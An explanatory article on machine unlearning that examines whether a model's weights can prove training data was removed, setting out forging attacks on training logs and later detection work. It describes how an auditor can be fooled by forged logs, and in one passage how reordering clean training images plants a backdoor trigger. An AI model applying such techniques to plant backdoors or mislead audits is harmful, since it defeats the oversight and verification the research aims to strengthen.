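# Can a model's final weights show that training data has been unlearned?

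## What unlearning is supposed to achieve, and what an inspector can see

Machine unlearning is a branch of machine learning that tries to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. Researchers call the chosen data the forget set and the rest of the training data the retain set.

Research on machine unlearning grew out of privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that a company erase their personal data, and machine-learning researchers often read it as covering models trained on the data as well as the stored records. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, call that reading common but unsettled. Since generative models arrived, researchers and policymakers have also looked to unlearning to deal with copyrighted material and dangerous knowledge, such as how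 to synthesise a toxic molecule.

Because of how training works, a trained model does not contain records that someone could find and delete, as an administrator can in a database.

### Training, and two ways to undo it

A neural network turns an input into an output by way of a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps. At each step the training program draws a minibatch, a small group of examples from the dataset, and computes the loss, a number that is large when the model's predictions on those examples are poor. It then works out the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, write the step in essentially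 this form:

$$\mathbf{w}_{t+1} = \mathbf{w}_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\nabla_{\mathbf{w}}\,\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{w}_t, x_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_t$ is the vector of weights after $t$ steps, $x_1,\dots,x_b$ are the examples in the minibatch, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step length. The procedure's full name is minibatch stochastic gradient descent.

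Each training step starts from the weights left by the earlier steps, so an example in the tenth minibatch affects the tenth update directly and all the later ones indirectly. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) lists this among the reasons unlearning is hard. Another is that training is partly random. Minibatches come in random order and parallel processors finish their work in no fixed sequence, so two training runs on the same data can end at different weights.

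Exact unlearning avoids the difficulty by retraining, wholly or in part, so that the forget set plays no role in the new model. The simplest version trains a new model from scratch on the retain set, which requires the compute of a full training run. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that needs less compute, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated). The developer splits the dataset into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. When someone withdraws an example, the developer needs to retrain only the model whose shard contains it. Within each shard, the developer adds the data to training slice by slice and saves the weights before each new slice. Retraining can then resume from the last copy saved before the withdrawn example was added.

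With 20 shards of 50 slices each, the scheme ran 4.63 times faster than full retraining for eight deletion requests on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Accuracy dropped by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection, the scheme was only 1.36 times faster, and the share of images for which the right label was among the model's five best guesses fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a network already trained on other data reduced that drop to about two points.

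*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) also limits the guarantee to deletion requests that do not depend on the models already published, and uses a modified scheme for people who look at the model before deciding what to withdraw. The developer also has to choose sharding before the first training run. Bogen and colleagues note that developers cannot add such a scheme to an existing model, such as Meta's Llama 3 405B.

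Approximate unlearning changes the trained weights directly, so that the model resembles one retrained without the forget set. *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020) describes a method in which the developer records, during training, each minibatch's update and which examples it contained. To unlearn, the developer takes the final weights and subtracts the updates from every minibatch that contained forget-set data.

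Subtracting recorded updates does not produce the same model as retraining, as a three-batch example from Graves and colleagues shows. If a developer trains a model on batches 0, 1 and 2 and then subtracts the update from batch 1, the update from batch 2 remains in the weights. That update was computed from weights that batch 1 had helped to produce, so it differs from the second update in a model trained only on batches 0 and 2. The difference from retraining stays small when few batches contain the data to be unlearned. The method also needs a lot of storage, because each recorded update is as large as the model itself. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) calls this storage requirement prohibitive for language models with billions of parameters, and adds that the method is useless to a developer who did not start recording before training began.

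Gradient ascent works on any finished model whose weights the developer has, without shards or records, which explains much of its appeal. The developer runs the training step on the forget set with the sign of the update reversed, so that the loss on those examples goes up. The method is crude and can damage knowledge that the developer wanted to keep. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes this known weakness and a steadier successor called negative preference optimization, which lowers the likelihood of the forget set relative to the original model.

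### Three targets

Researchers hold these methods to three different standards and sometimes slide from one to another without saying so.

Under the reachability definition, a model counts as unlearned if its weights could have come from training without the forget set. This is a test of a single set of weights. Thudi and colleagues find that this definition underlies much of the earlier work on approximate unlearning.

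The distributional definition applies to an algorithm instead. Because training involves chance, retraining can produce different models, some more likely than others. An unlearning algorithm succeeds if its output has the same distribution as retraining, or nearly the same. Bourtoule and colleagues require the two distributions to be identical. Certified unlearning requires a proof that they are close, with parameters ε and δ specifying how close.

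Suppose retraining on the retain set would end at weights A in 99 runs out of 100 and at weights B in the other one. An algorithm that always returns B satisfies the reachability definition but badly fails the distributional one, and nobody could detect the failure by inspecting B. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of verification methods, defines exact unlearning by matching distributions but then restates it, "equivalently", as the much weaker requirement that the model be one that retraining could produce.

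The remaining standard is that nobody can recover the knowledge from the model. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* describes a strict form called deep unlearning, which requires that nobody can infer the target fact even from the facts the model keeps. Retraining does not guarantee this. Bogen and colleagues imagine a developer who retrains a model without one person's records but with the records of many similar people. A user who enters that person's address and demographic details may still get a sound inference about the person's health. The unlearning would still be perfect under both of the other definitions. Conversely, a model with every weight set to zero meets the recovery standard because it holds no knowledge, but no ordinary retraining run would produce it.

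An unlearning method can aim at one standard and be tested against another. Amnesiac unlearning tries to undo training steps, but Graves and colleagues evaluate it largely by attacking the model with membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given example was in the training data, and model inversion, which reconstructs what a class of examples looks like. Resistance to these attacks is evidence about what they can recover, but it doesn't show how the weights compare with those that retraining without the data would produce.

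### What an inspector may hold

The inspector might be a regulator, an outside auditor or the person who asked for the deletion. The company that trained the model may have reason to save itself the trouble, and Thudi and colleagues assume exactly such a company, one that wants to claim unlearning while leaving its model untouched. How much the inspector can establish depends on what the company hands over. From least to most:

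1. Query access. The inspector sends inputs and reads outputs. That is enough for some kinds of membership inference, and for tests with planted markers, in which data owners hide a trigger in their own data before training and check after the deletion whether the model still reacts to it.
2. The final weights. The inspector can read every number in the model, measure what happens inside it on a given input, and train a copy of it further. The weights come without a history.
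3. The training log, meaning the sequence of saved checkpoints and the minibatches that led from each to the next. The inspector recomputes steps and checks that they land on the recorded checkpoints. They never land exactly, because different hardware rounds differently, so the inspector has to allow for some reproduction error.
4. The right to rerun the algorithm. The inspector can train and unlearn as often as needed, on data of the inspector's choosing.
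5. A cryptographic proof of what the company ran. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the inspector that a computation followed the stated rules, without revealing the data or the weights.

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) describes an auditor who is allowed to repeat training and unlearning with randomly chosen forget sets. From each finished model, the auditor tries to guess which batches were trained on and then unlearned, and which were never used in training. Reliable guessing gives a lower bound on ε, where zero would mean no detectable trace. Gradient ascent and other methods without guarantees produced lower bounds that often exceeded 50, while certified methods produced very small ones. This is strong evidence about the algorithms on the image and text data tested, but it cannot show that a company ran a certified method on the model it deployed.

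A cryptographic proof is meant to close that gap. In the scheme that *zkUnlearner* (2025) takes as its starting point, the company commits to a dataset and a model and proves that the model was trained on that dataset. After a deletion request, it retrains without the withdrawn data and issues a new proof. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes a system that also proves that a given data point is no longer in the dataset (non-membership). However, *ZK-APEX* (2025) reports that recent proofs of this kind cover only full retraining, which makes them require too much computation to be practical. It also reports that a company can still cheat by training on retained examples whose gradients mimic those of the removed ones.

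The disputed theoretical results concern an inspector who holds the final weights. In 2019, Bourtoule and colleagues noted that two models trained on different datasets "do not necessarily have different parameters". Their evidence of unlearning was instead that the training algorithm had been run correctly. Thudi and colleagues developed this observation about parameters into a theorem about forging, and they conclude from it that no one can certify that a model has unlearned by examining its weights.

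### Suppression and removal

With language models, people mostly want to know whether the information is still in the weights. Suppose the training text included a web page with somebody's private phone number, and the developer runs gradient ascent on that page until the model stops giving the number when asked. The number may only be suppressed, meaning that the weights still encode it but the model doesn't produce it in reply to ordinary questions. A cleverly worded prompt might then bring it out, and so might a relearning attack, which is a short period of further training on text that does not contain the number. Or the number may have been removed, meaning that the weights no longer encode it in any form and an attacker with full access could do no better than guess. Someone who only asks the model for the number sees the same result in both cases.

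Bogen and colleagues use "removal" slightly differently, to mean taking data out of the training set. In their phone-number example, a model retrained without the number may still produce it, because the model can generalise from the many other phone numbers in the remaining data.

The evidence so far indicates that suppression is common. Bogen and colleagues classify most unlearning methods for generative AI as output suppression, and find them closer to alignment training, which steers a model's behaviour, than to unlearning. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) puts most gradient-based methods at the lowest level of its scale, where the knowledge may remain in the parameters and may be recoverable with adversarial prompts. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) describes persuasive prompts that reactivate neighbouring knowledge, and treats their success as a sign that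 unlearning has not fully erased the information.

These judgements all concern methods that people have tried. The inherency claim goes further, holding that post-hoc gradient-based unlearning by its nature suppresses, whatever its objective. The results about weights can look like support for this claim, because if the same weights can arise with or without the forget set, perhaps adjusting weights never removes anything. Another reading is that the results only show that removal should be defined by the procedure the developer ran or by the attacks the model withstands, rather than by the weights. Which reading is right depends on whether a limit on what an inspector can prove from a set of weights is also a limit on what a developer can remove from them.

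## The argument that weights do not record which data produced them

A minibatch update averages the gradients of, say, a thousand examples into one number for each weight, and a different thousand examples could have given nearly the same numbers. Thudi and colleagues based their case against the reachability definition on this fact. If a company can find data outside the forget set that would have produced each of its updates, its weights could have come from training without the forget set, so they satisfy the definition before anyone has changed them.

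Thudi and colleagues presented the work at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2022, but the view they argued against persisted. In 2025 Xue and colleagues still described the usual aim of unlearning as bringing a model's parameters or behaviour close to those of a model that never saw the data.

### Two batches with the same gradient

A model with a single weight can show the effect. The model predicts $y$ from $x$ as $wx$, and the loss on an example $(x, y)$ is $\tfrac12(wx-y)^2$, so the gradient is $x(wx-y)$. Suppose the weight is 1 and batch A consists of the examples (1, 0) and (1, −2). Their gradients are 1 and 3, with a mean of 2. Batch B consists of (2, 1) and (1, −1), whose gradients are both 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, either batch moves the weight from 1 to 0.8, so someone who sees only those two values cannot tell which batch was used.

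The mean gradient of A is $w + 1$ and that of B is $2.5w - 0.5$, so the two match only at $w = 1$. At $w = 0.8$ the means are 1.8 and 1.5, so another step on A would take the weight to 0.62 and another step on B would take it to 0.65. A forger who put B in place of A at the first step therefore has to search for a new substitute at the next one. Changing the example (2, 1) in B to (2, 0.7) would work, because both gradients in the altered batch are 1.8 at the new weight, which matches the mean of A.

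The order of the batches also affects the result, which is 0.65 after training on A and then B and 0.62 after training on B and then A.

Forging grew out of research on the order in which models receive their training data. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) studied an attacker who controls how a training program receives its data but cannot alter the data. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, their network normally reached about 90.5% accuracy on new images. When the attacker regrouped the training images by their loss, the best models reached only 26% to 31%.

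The attacker could also pick genuine images whose average gradient resembled that of doctored ones. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues used this method to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's prediction, with only clean, correctly labeled images. The trigger worked 91% of the time on average for an attacker with access to the model, compared with 99% when the attacker used doctored images. Shumailov and his co-author Nicolas Papernot then worked with Thudi and Jia on a new use of the method, in which a company imitates updates from data it has promised to forget.

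For the trick to work, Shumailov and colleagues require the covariance matrix of the gradients to be non-singular, which means that the gradients of the available examples vary in every direction in which the weights can move. If no available example changes a particular weight, no selection of those examples will imitate an update that changes that weight.

### Training logs and how a company could forge one

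*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the training log as a way to settle who had trained a model. An owner whose weights had leaked could use the log to show that the work was theirs, and a contractor could show that it had done the training a client paid for. The paper's log also records settings such as the learning rate, and a verifier may recompute only some of the steps to save compute.

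In practice, trainers save the weights only every so many steps. According to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), the verifier sets the tolerance above the reproduction error and far below the distance between the final weights of separate training runs.

Thudi and colleagues turn this into a definition. Write $g(\mathbf{w}, \hat{\mathbf{x}})$ for the weights that one training step produces from weights $\mathbf{w}$ and minibatch $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. A log is valid with tolerance $\varepsilon$ if, at every step $i$,

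$$\lVert \mathbf{w}_{i+1} - g(\mathbf{w}_i, \hat{\mathbf{x}}_i)\rVert \le \varepsilon .$$

On their account, a model could have come from a dataset exactly when a valid log leads to the model and all the minibatches in that log come from the dataset. The minibatches can be in any order.

A forging map takes an error-free log on a dataset $D$ and returns a valid log on another dataset $D'$. It swaps the minibatches and leaves the checkpoints alone:

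$$\{(\mathbf{w}_i, \hat{\mathbf{x}}_i)\} \;\longmapsto\; \{(\mathbf{w}_i, \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i)\}.$$

If such a map exists for all the logs that $D$ can produce from given starting weights, $D'$ forges $D$. If one also exists in the other direction, the two datasets are forgeable. For unlearning, $D'$ is a dataset without the forget set.

Suppose the one-weight model trained on batch A twice, and the company now wants to claim that it trained on batch B twice.

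| Step | Recorded start | Recorded end | Batch really used | Batch claimed | End recomputed from the claimed batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | A | B | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.62 | A | B | 0.65 |

Recomputing the second step gives a weight that differs from the recorded one by 0.03. An inspector with a tolerance of 0.05 accepts the log, and one with a tolerance of 0.01 rejects it. The tolerance applies only to this recomputation. The recorded weight is still 0.62, the same as in the model the company deploys. The forged log ends at exactly the same model as the true one, and only its explanation of how each checkpoint led to the next is approximate.

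The inspector also starts each recomputation from a recorded checkpoint, which keeps errors from building up. Rerunning the whole training on the claimed batches would be a stricter test. In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove that the two runs can stay close even then, if the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), the steps are short enough and the substitute example keeps giving a close enough gradient. The final weights then differ by less than the gradient mismatch at the first forged step. Neural network losses are not generally strongly convex, and small differences early in training can grow into large ones.

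Jia and colleagues had argued that working backwards from the final weights to a plausible training log takes at least as much work as training. They were considering a thief who has the weights and even the dataset, but doesn't know the trainer's random choices and so would have to reconstruct the whole history. A company that wants to fake unlearning wrote the original log, so it has every checkpoint and needs new minibatches only for the steps that used the forget set. Thudi and colleagues therefore say that they are not attacking proof-of-learning in its original role.

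### How the reachability definition collapses

Thudi and colleagues use a story about Lego bricks borrowed from friends to ask whether a company may keep its model unchanged when two people have given it identical examples and one of them withdraws. Under the reachability definition it may, because training could have used the remaining copy in place of the withdrawn one. Forging extends this to examples that look nothing alike, provided they have the same effect on the weights at the steps in question.

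Theorem 1 states that two datasets are forgeable without error ($\varepsilon = 0$) if and only if they can produce the same sequences of checkpoints. A forging map leaves the checkpoints unchanged, so any sequence that $D$ can produce, $D'$ can also produce, and the map in the other direction gives the reverse. Conversely, if the two datasets can produce the same sequences, then for each log on $D$ there are minibatches from $D'$ that lead through the same checkpoints. Choosing such minibatches for every log defines a forging map.

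Batch A has a perfect forgery of this kind, made of two copies of the example (1, −1). Their mean gradient is $w + 1$, the same as A's at every weight, so the two batches lead to the same checkpoints from any starting point. A single copy would be enough under *zkUnlearner*'s looser definition, which lets the substitute batch differ in size from the original. If the person behind (1, 0) withdraws it, the company can point to a dataset without that example that leads to exactly the weights it already has. Under the reachability definition, the model has then unlearned the example, even though its weights haven't changed.

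Perfect forgeability is also transitive, meaning that if $D$ is forgeable with $D'$ and $D'$ with $D''$, then $D$ is forgeable with $D''$. Forging maps cannot be chained this way when the tolerance is positive, because each map requires an error-free log but outputs one with errors. Thudi and colleagues say that Theorem 1 adds little to the argument about unlearning. Real data will rarely match as neatly as in the one-weight example, and their argument relies on approximate forgeries.

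Some replacements are easy to find. If moving an example a short distance changes its update by at most $L$ times that distance, any replacement within $\varepsilon/L$ of the original produces an update within $\varepsilon$ of the original's, so a slightly retouched photograph can replace the unedited one. A dataset varied enough to approximate every update training might require could forge a family of other datasets, though Thudi and colleagues concede that such a dataset might be hard to construct.

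The argument also extends from single models to distributions of models. Several training sequences on $D$ may correspond to one forged sequence on $D'$. If the company draws each forged sequence with a probability equal to the sum of the probabilities of the original sequences that correspond to it, training on $D'$ yields the same distribution of checkpoints as training on $D$.

This objection to the distributional definition depends on who chooses the sampling rule. The definition compares an unlearning algorithm with retraining on the retain set, and retraining ordinarily draws minibatches uniformly at random. A sampling rule built to reproduce the old model makes it a different algorithm. A company could rely on such a rule only if the definition did not specify how minibatches are sampled.

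### Why large batches are easy to imitate

The main proof shows that approximate forgeries become likely as batches grow. It covers any training rule that averages over a minibatch, including minibatch stochastic gradient descent.

Fix a checkpoint $\mathbf{w}$ and draw one example at random from the distribution that supplies the data. The updated weights $g(\mathbf{w}, x)$ then vary at random around some mean $\mu$. Let $\sigma^2$ be their total variance, the sum of the variances of all the individual weights. Averaging over a minibatch of $b$ independent examples leaves the mean at $\mu$ and reduces the total variance to $\sigma^2/b$. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative random quantity can greatly exceed its average. For the squared distance from $\mu$ it gives

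$$\mathbb{P}\big(\lVert g(\mathbf{w}, \hat{\mathbf{x}}) - \mu\rVert \ge \varepsilon\big) \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

Call the right-hand side $q$. The original minibatch's update lies within $\varepsilon$ of the mean with probability at least $1-q$. If $D'$ contains $n$ independent minibatches, the probability that none of their updates lies within $\varepsilon$ of the mean is at most $q^n$, so at least one does with probability at least $1-q^n$. Two updates within $\varepsilon$ of the same point are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, so a match at this step has probability at least $(1-q)(1-q^n)$.

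A log has many steps. Let $m$ be the greatest number of steps in any log and $\alpha$ the number of logs to forge, and use the largest variance at any checkpoint, $\sigma^2_{\max}$. By Theorem 2, $D'$ forges $D$ with tolerance $2\varepsilon$ with probability at least

$$\left[\left(1-\frac{\sigma^2_{\max}}{b\varepsilon^2}\right)\left(1-\left(\frac{\sigma^2_{\max}}{b\varepsilon^2}\right)^{n}\right)\right]^{m\alpha}.$$

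For a single log of 100 steps, with ten minibatches in $D'$, a variance of 1, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 100,000 examples in each minibatch, $q$ is 0.001. The term $q^{10}$ is negligible, so the bound is $0.999^{100}$, or about 0.90. If $\varepsilon$ is tightened to 0.001 with the same minibatches, $q$ rises to 10, which makes the bound vacuous because no probability exceeds 1. Getting back to 0.90 would require about a billion examples in each minibatch, and about ten billion in $D'$.

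As $b$ grows without limit while the other quantities stay fixed, the probability goes to 1 for any positive tolerance. Theorem 3 applies this limit to a company that chooses its own batch size and can draw new data indefinitely from a distribution in which every individual data point has probability zero. With probability 1, two separate draws share no examples. The company keeps adding data and enlarging its batches until a forgery exists. So for every $\varepsilon > 0$ and almost every dataset $D$, some larger finite dataset containing $D$ has a forgery that consists entirely of other examples.

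Thudi and colleagues conclude from this (Corollary 2) that unlearning by minibatch stochastic gradient descent "is not well-defined over the logs (and thus the models)" of finite datasets. For any positive tolerance the inspector picks, there are datasets for which a valid log cannot establish which data the program used. The final weights are one entry in the log, so they cannot establish it either.

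### How far the proof reaches

Some gaps in the proof look repairable. For example, the proof raises the single-step probability to a power, which assumes that the steps are independent, even though they all use the same set of minibatches from $D'$. Adding the failure probabilities of the steps avoids that assumption and again gives 0.90 in the example above.

The proof also treats each checkpoint as fixed while the minibatches are still random. This is correct on a first pass through fresh data, when the program draws each minibatch after reaching the checkpoint. On a later pass, the weights already depend on the minibatch because the model has trained on it before. Thudi and colleagues also treat the largest variance as constant while $b$ grows, although changing the batch size leads training through different checkpoints. Assuming a single pass and an upper bound on the variance at every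 checkpoint training could reach would probably close both gaps. Dixit and colleagues instead treat the original data and the finished training run as given, so that only the replacement data can vary. This matches how forging works, since it starts after training has ended.

For $D'$ to forge $D$ in the full sense, it must match every log that $D$ could have produced. If $D$ has ten minibatches and a program may use any of them at each of 100 steps, there are $10^{100}$ such logs, and the bound would require around $10^{105}$ examples per minibatch. But a company only has to forge the one log it hands over, and the bound is loose because it relies on Markov's inequality. If gradient size is capped, sharper inequalities require a batch size that grows only with the logarithm of the number of logs.

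The argument depends more on the assumption that the data are independent draws from one distribution, which is harder to rely on when there are outliers. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) uses forging to let a company dispute the result of a membership inference test, but also proves that this is sometimes impossible. The proof uses logistic regression, a simple classifier in which the gradient on an example is always a multiple of the example's input $x$. Suppose all the retained inputs have zero in their third coordinate and the withdrawn one does not. With a batch size of 1, every retained example gives a gradient whose third component is zero. Unless the model already predicts the withdrawn example's label perfectly, that example gives a gradient with a nonzero third component, which no retained example can reproduce.

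Larger batches do not help here, because an average of zeros is still zero, so training on the retain set by this rule would never move the third weight. If an inspector knows the starting weights and finds that the third one has moved by more than rounding error, they can conclude from the final weights alone that the retain set did not produce them. The model is tiny and the data are contrived, but the example refutes the broadest version of the claim, that weights can never reveal anything about their training data. The retained gradients here also fail the non-singularity condition of Shumailov and colleagues.

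Theorem 3 still holds because it allows the company to collect more data. If the distribution contains other inputs with a non-zero third coordinate, collecting enough of them will eventually produce a match. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) object that no real adversary can sample indefinitely or access the underlying distribution. They add that there are only finitely many images, since pixels take discrete values. That undermines the zero-probability assumption, and two ever-growing samples from a finite set would eventually overlap. But unlearning only requires $D'$ to leave out the forget set, so $D'$ may overlap with the rest of $D$.

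It also matters whether one fixes the tolerance or the dataset first. Theorem 3 gives a suitable larger dataset for each tolerance, but not a single dataset whose forgery passes at every tolerance, since a stricter tolerance may require a larger dataset. Dixit and colleagues instead fix the training run and ask how much of the space of possible data can replace a given example as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

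In the one-weight model at $w = 1$, the single examples whose gradient is exactly 2 lie on the curve $y = x - 2/x$, which passes through both examples of batch B. Allowing an error of $\varepsilon$ widens the curve into a strip, whose area within any bounded region away from $x = 0$ shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Dixit and colleagues show that, for general smooth losses under some regularity conditions, the volume shrinks at least as fast as a multiple of $\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the data and $r$, which is smaller than $d$, is the number of directions in which a matrix built from the model's gradients varies little.

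This is consistent with Theorem 2, because substitutes become rare as the tolerance approaches zero at a fixed batch size and common as the batches grow at a fixed tolerance. Even a strip of tiny area contains points, so a deliberate search may find a substitute that random draws would almost never hit.

The step from Theorem 3 to Corollary 2 is open to more doubt. Thudi and colleagues reason that a definition that fails for one finite dataset is not a good one for finite datasets in general. Mathematicians do hold definitions to that standard, but they also repair them by excluding the cases that fail, as division excludes zero. Nobody can specify the exclusion here, because Thudi and colleagues prove that forgeable datasets exist without showing what they look like, as they admit in a footnote. The corollary supports the claim that no test of weights or logs alone can be right for every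 finite dataset. It does not settle whether a particular company could have reached its weights without a particular record, and showing that it could have would require finding the forgery.

### The search for forgeries on MNIST

Thudi and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network, on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. For training steps whose minibatch contained a chosen image, they searched random minibatches from the rest of the data for the one whose update came closest to the original. They measured success by the verification error, the distance between the recorded checkpoint and the one that the substitute minibatch produces.

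With batches of 1,000 images, the error was around $10^{-6}$ across 100 trials with different images and checkpoints. The size of the pool of substitute images made little difference. Batch size mattered far more, as expected from Theorem 2. The error dropped steeply as batches grew to 1,000 and more gradually after that, although in these runs it levelled off nearer $10^{-5}$. Even when all the substitutes came from a fixed set of only 1,000 images, the error stayed below $10^{-4}$. Thudi and colleagues take this to mean that a company could deny having trained on most of its training data at once.

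These errors are distances between weights, and they look small partly because the learning rate is 0.01. An error of $10^{-6}$ in the weights corresponds to a mismatch of about $10^{-4}$ between the gradients. Still, the search succeeded even though the non-singularity condition did not hold, because the gradients of 60,000 images can vary in at most 59,999 directions and the version of LeNet-5 that Kong and colleagues describe has about 61,700 weights. Evidently, an approximate match does not require the gradients to vary in every direction.

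Thudi and colleagues forged individual training steps chosen at random. A complete false log needs a good substitute for an image every time training used it, which is normally once per pass through the data. Kong and colleagues later built complete logs, with batches of 100. They counted a forgery as valid if the model rebuilt from it stayed close to the original and membership inference attacks gave the same results on both. By that standard, they report success for at least 98.8% of the examples in MNIST and 87.8% in CIFAR-10.

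Removing a single record is easier than the proof implies. The proof replaces whole minibatches, but a company that has to disown one image can keep the rest of the batch. In a batch of 1,000, swapping one image changes the average gradient by a thousandth of the difference between the two images' gradients, and Suliman and colleagues describe the single example's effect as "drowned out". They also measured reproduction errors of about $10^{-8}$ for LeNet-5 on a single graphics card, and argue that an informed inspector could therefore detect the existing forgeries.

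### The authors' own conclusion

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of algorithms, so the only claim a company can have audited is that it ran a particular procedure in a form outsiders can check. They compare this with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee for statistics about people, which is a property of the algorithm that analyses a dataset and not of the dataset itself.

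They say their result invalidates all existing approaches to approximate unlearning. Their explanation is narrower. It says that these methods can justify a claim of unlearning only by the process used, while most earlier work had looked at the outcome. The proofs support the narrower claim. In every forgery, the company leaves its weights unchanged, so they still encode whatever they encoded before about the forget set. None of the theorems covers a case where a developer changes the weights to remove knowledge and fails.

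Thudi and colleagues answer "Not exactly" to the question of whether their work jeopardises all progress on unlearning so far. Retraining still excludes the data if the company really does it, and certified unlearning keeps its guarantee as long as someone verifies that the company ran the certified algorithm. However, they think the field has to redefine unlearning, and they leave open whether "training without the data" is the right starting point.

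Thudi and colleagues consider restricting training so that forgeries become harder to find. Banning changes to logs would not be enough, because the company could write a new log, and a rule that it may train only once would be hard to enforce. Even if the company had to prove which data went into each computation, it could run the computation on the forged examples. An inspector would also have to control where the data came from, and Thudi and colleagues leave the design of such controls to later work.

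## The reply that false training records can be detected

A forged log passes inspection only because the inspector allows some error when recomputing each step. Thudi and colleagues proved that forgeries exist for every positive tolerance, but their proof lets the company choose its batch size and collect as much data as it likes. Three later groups of researchers studied cases where the inspector sets a strict tolerance and the company has to work with realistic data, and all three conclude that forging is weaker than the theorem suggests.

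### An inspector who allows no error

Teodora Baluta and four co-authors argue in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) that false training records can be detected because computers are deterministic. An inspector who has the company's random seeds, software and hardware should be able to reproduce a genuine training log to the last bit, so any difference points to tampering. Baluta's doctoral thesis, *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), gives a longer version of the argument.

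To get past such an inspector, a company needs a second minibatch that leads to exactly the same next checkpoint. When the substitute batch's gradients are subtracted from the true batch's, examples that appear in both cancel, and the remaining gradients, some with a plus sign and some with a minus, must add up to zero for every weight. Deciding whether a dataset contains such a combination seems as hard as integer programming, which has no known fast general method. Baluta therefore tests a simpler condition that is enough to rule out a forgery.

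The test assumes fixed-point arithmetic, in which the computer stores every number as a whole number of tiny units. Each component of a gradient is then either even or odd, and changing its sign doesn't change which. Zero is even, so if a signed combination of gradients adds up to zero, the plain sum of the same gradients must be even in every component. If no group of examples in the dataset has gradients with such a sum, no exact forgery exists. A computer can check whether there is such a group by recording each component as even or odd and applying Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations.

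Baluta illustrates the test with three examples and three weights. In units of 1/4, the gradients are (4, 8, 15), (−8, 5, 8) and (1, 8, 4). Each gradient has one odd component, in a different position from the others, so the sum of any group of them has at least one odd component. Therefore, no two different batches drawn from these examples can produce the same update.

Baluta tested networks on which earlier researchers had reported forgeries: LeNet-5 on MNIST and two larger networks on CIFAR-10, the largest with 5.7 million weights. At each of 55 checkpoints, the test covered 400 batches of 64 examples, with gradients kept to 26 binary places. Every checkpoint passed, which means no exact forgery from those examples was possible.

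This result would be expected if the last bits of the gradients behaved like coin flips. The expected number of groups with an even sum in every component would then be about $2^{m-n}$ for $m$ examples and $n$ weights. For LeNet-5, with 25,600 examples and 61,706 weights, that is $2^{-36{,}106}$. Baluta expects the last bits to be noisy in roughly this way, so a checkpoint should pass the test whenever the weights comfortably outnumber the examples. Passing rules out exact matches but not approximate ones. None of the five LeNet-5 checkpoints Baluta examined passed with 13 binary places, but all five passed with 21. Thirteen places correspond to a precision of about $10^{-4}$, which leaves room for approximate forgeries like those Baluta reproduced.

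The test is more limited than Baluta (2023) suggested when presenting it in a talk as a way for courts to settle, beyond reasonable doubt, whether a company had trained on an artist's work. It applies only when the forger is restricted to examples from the dataset that the company has released. Baluta acknowledges that the result does not cover a company that can invent examples or gather more data until the test fails. The test also requires the model to have more weights than the dataset has examples. Baluta's counterexample is T5-base, a language model with about 220 million weights, whose training text contains an estimated 365 million records.

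Moreover, passing the test at one step rules out only false logs that change the batch at that step. The company may have used the disputed record at another step, so an inspector who wants to confirm that it wasn't used has to test every step. At the speeds Baluta reports, testing one epoch (a full run through the data) would take about six hours for LeNet-5 with batches of 64, and about twelve days for the middle-sized network.

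Baluta also continued training from approximately forged checkpoints on the original data, and found that the weights eventually drifted away from those of the original run. An inspector who restarts from each recorded checkpoint never sees this drift. Rerunning the whole training would reveal it, but would prove little unless the arithmetic was identical, because rounding errors also grow in honest runs. Baluta found that differences of around $10^{-14}$, caused only by adding the same gradients in a different order, grew to between $3\times10^{-3}$ and $6\times10^{-3}$ in the most affected weight after five more epochs.

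### Measuring honest and forged errors

Suliman and colleagues accept that an inspector might insist on exact agreement for some models, such as medical ones, but object that the original hardware is often unavailable. They count a forgery as successful if its error is no larger than reproduction error, because the company can then blame the difference on the hardware. They presented their measurements at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025.

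Suliman and colleagues trace reproduction error mainly to auto-tuning. Before a computation starts, the software times several versions of each routine and picks the fastest. Different versions add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. They trained four models, recomputed each logged step ten times, and recorded the largest distance between the recomputed weights and the logged ones.

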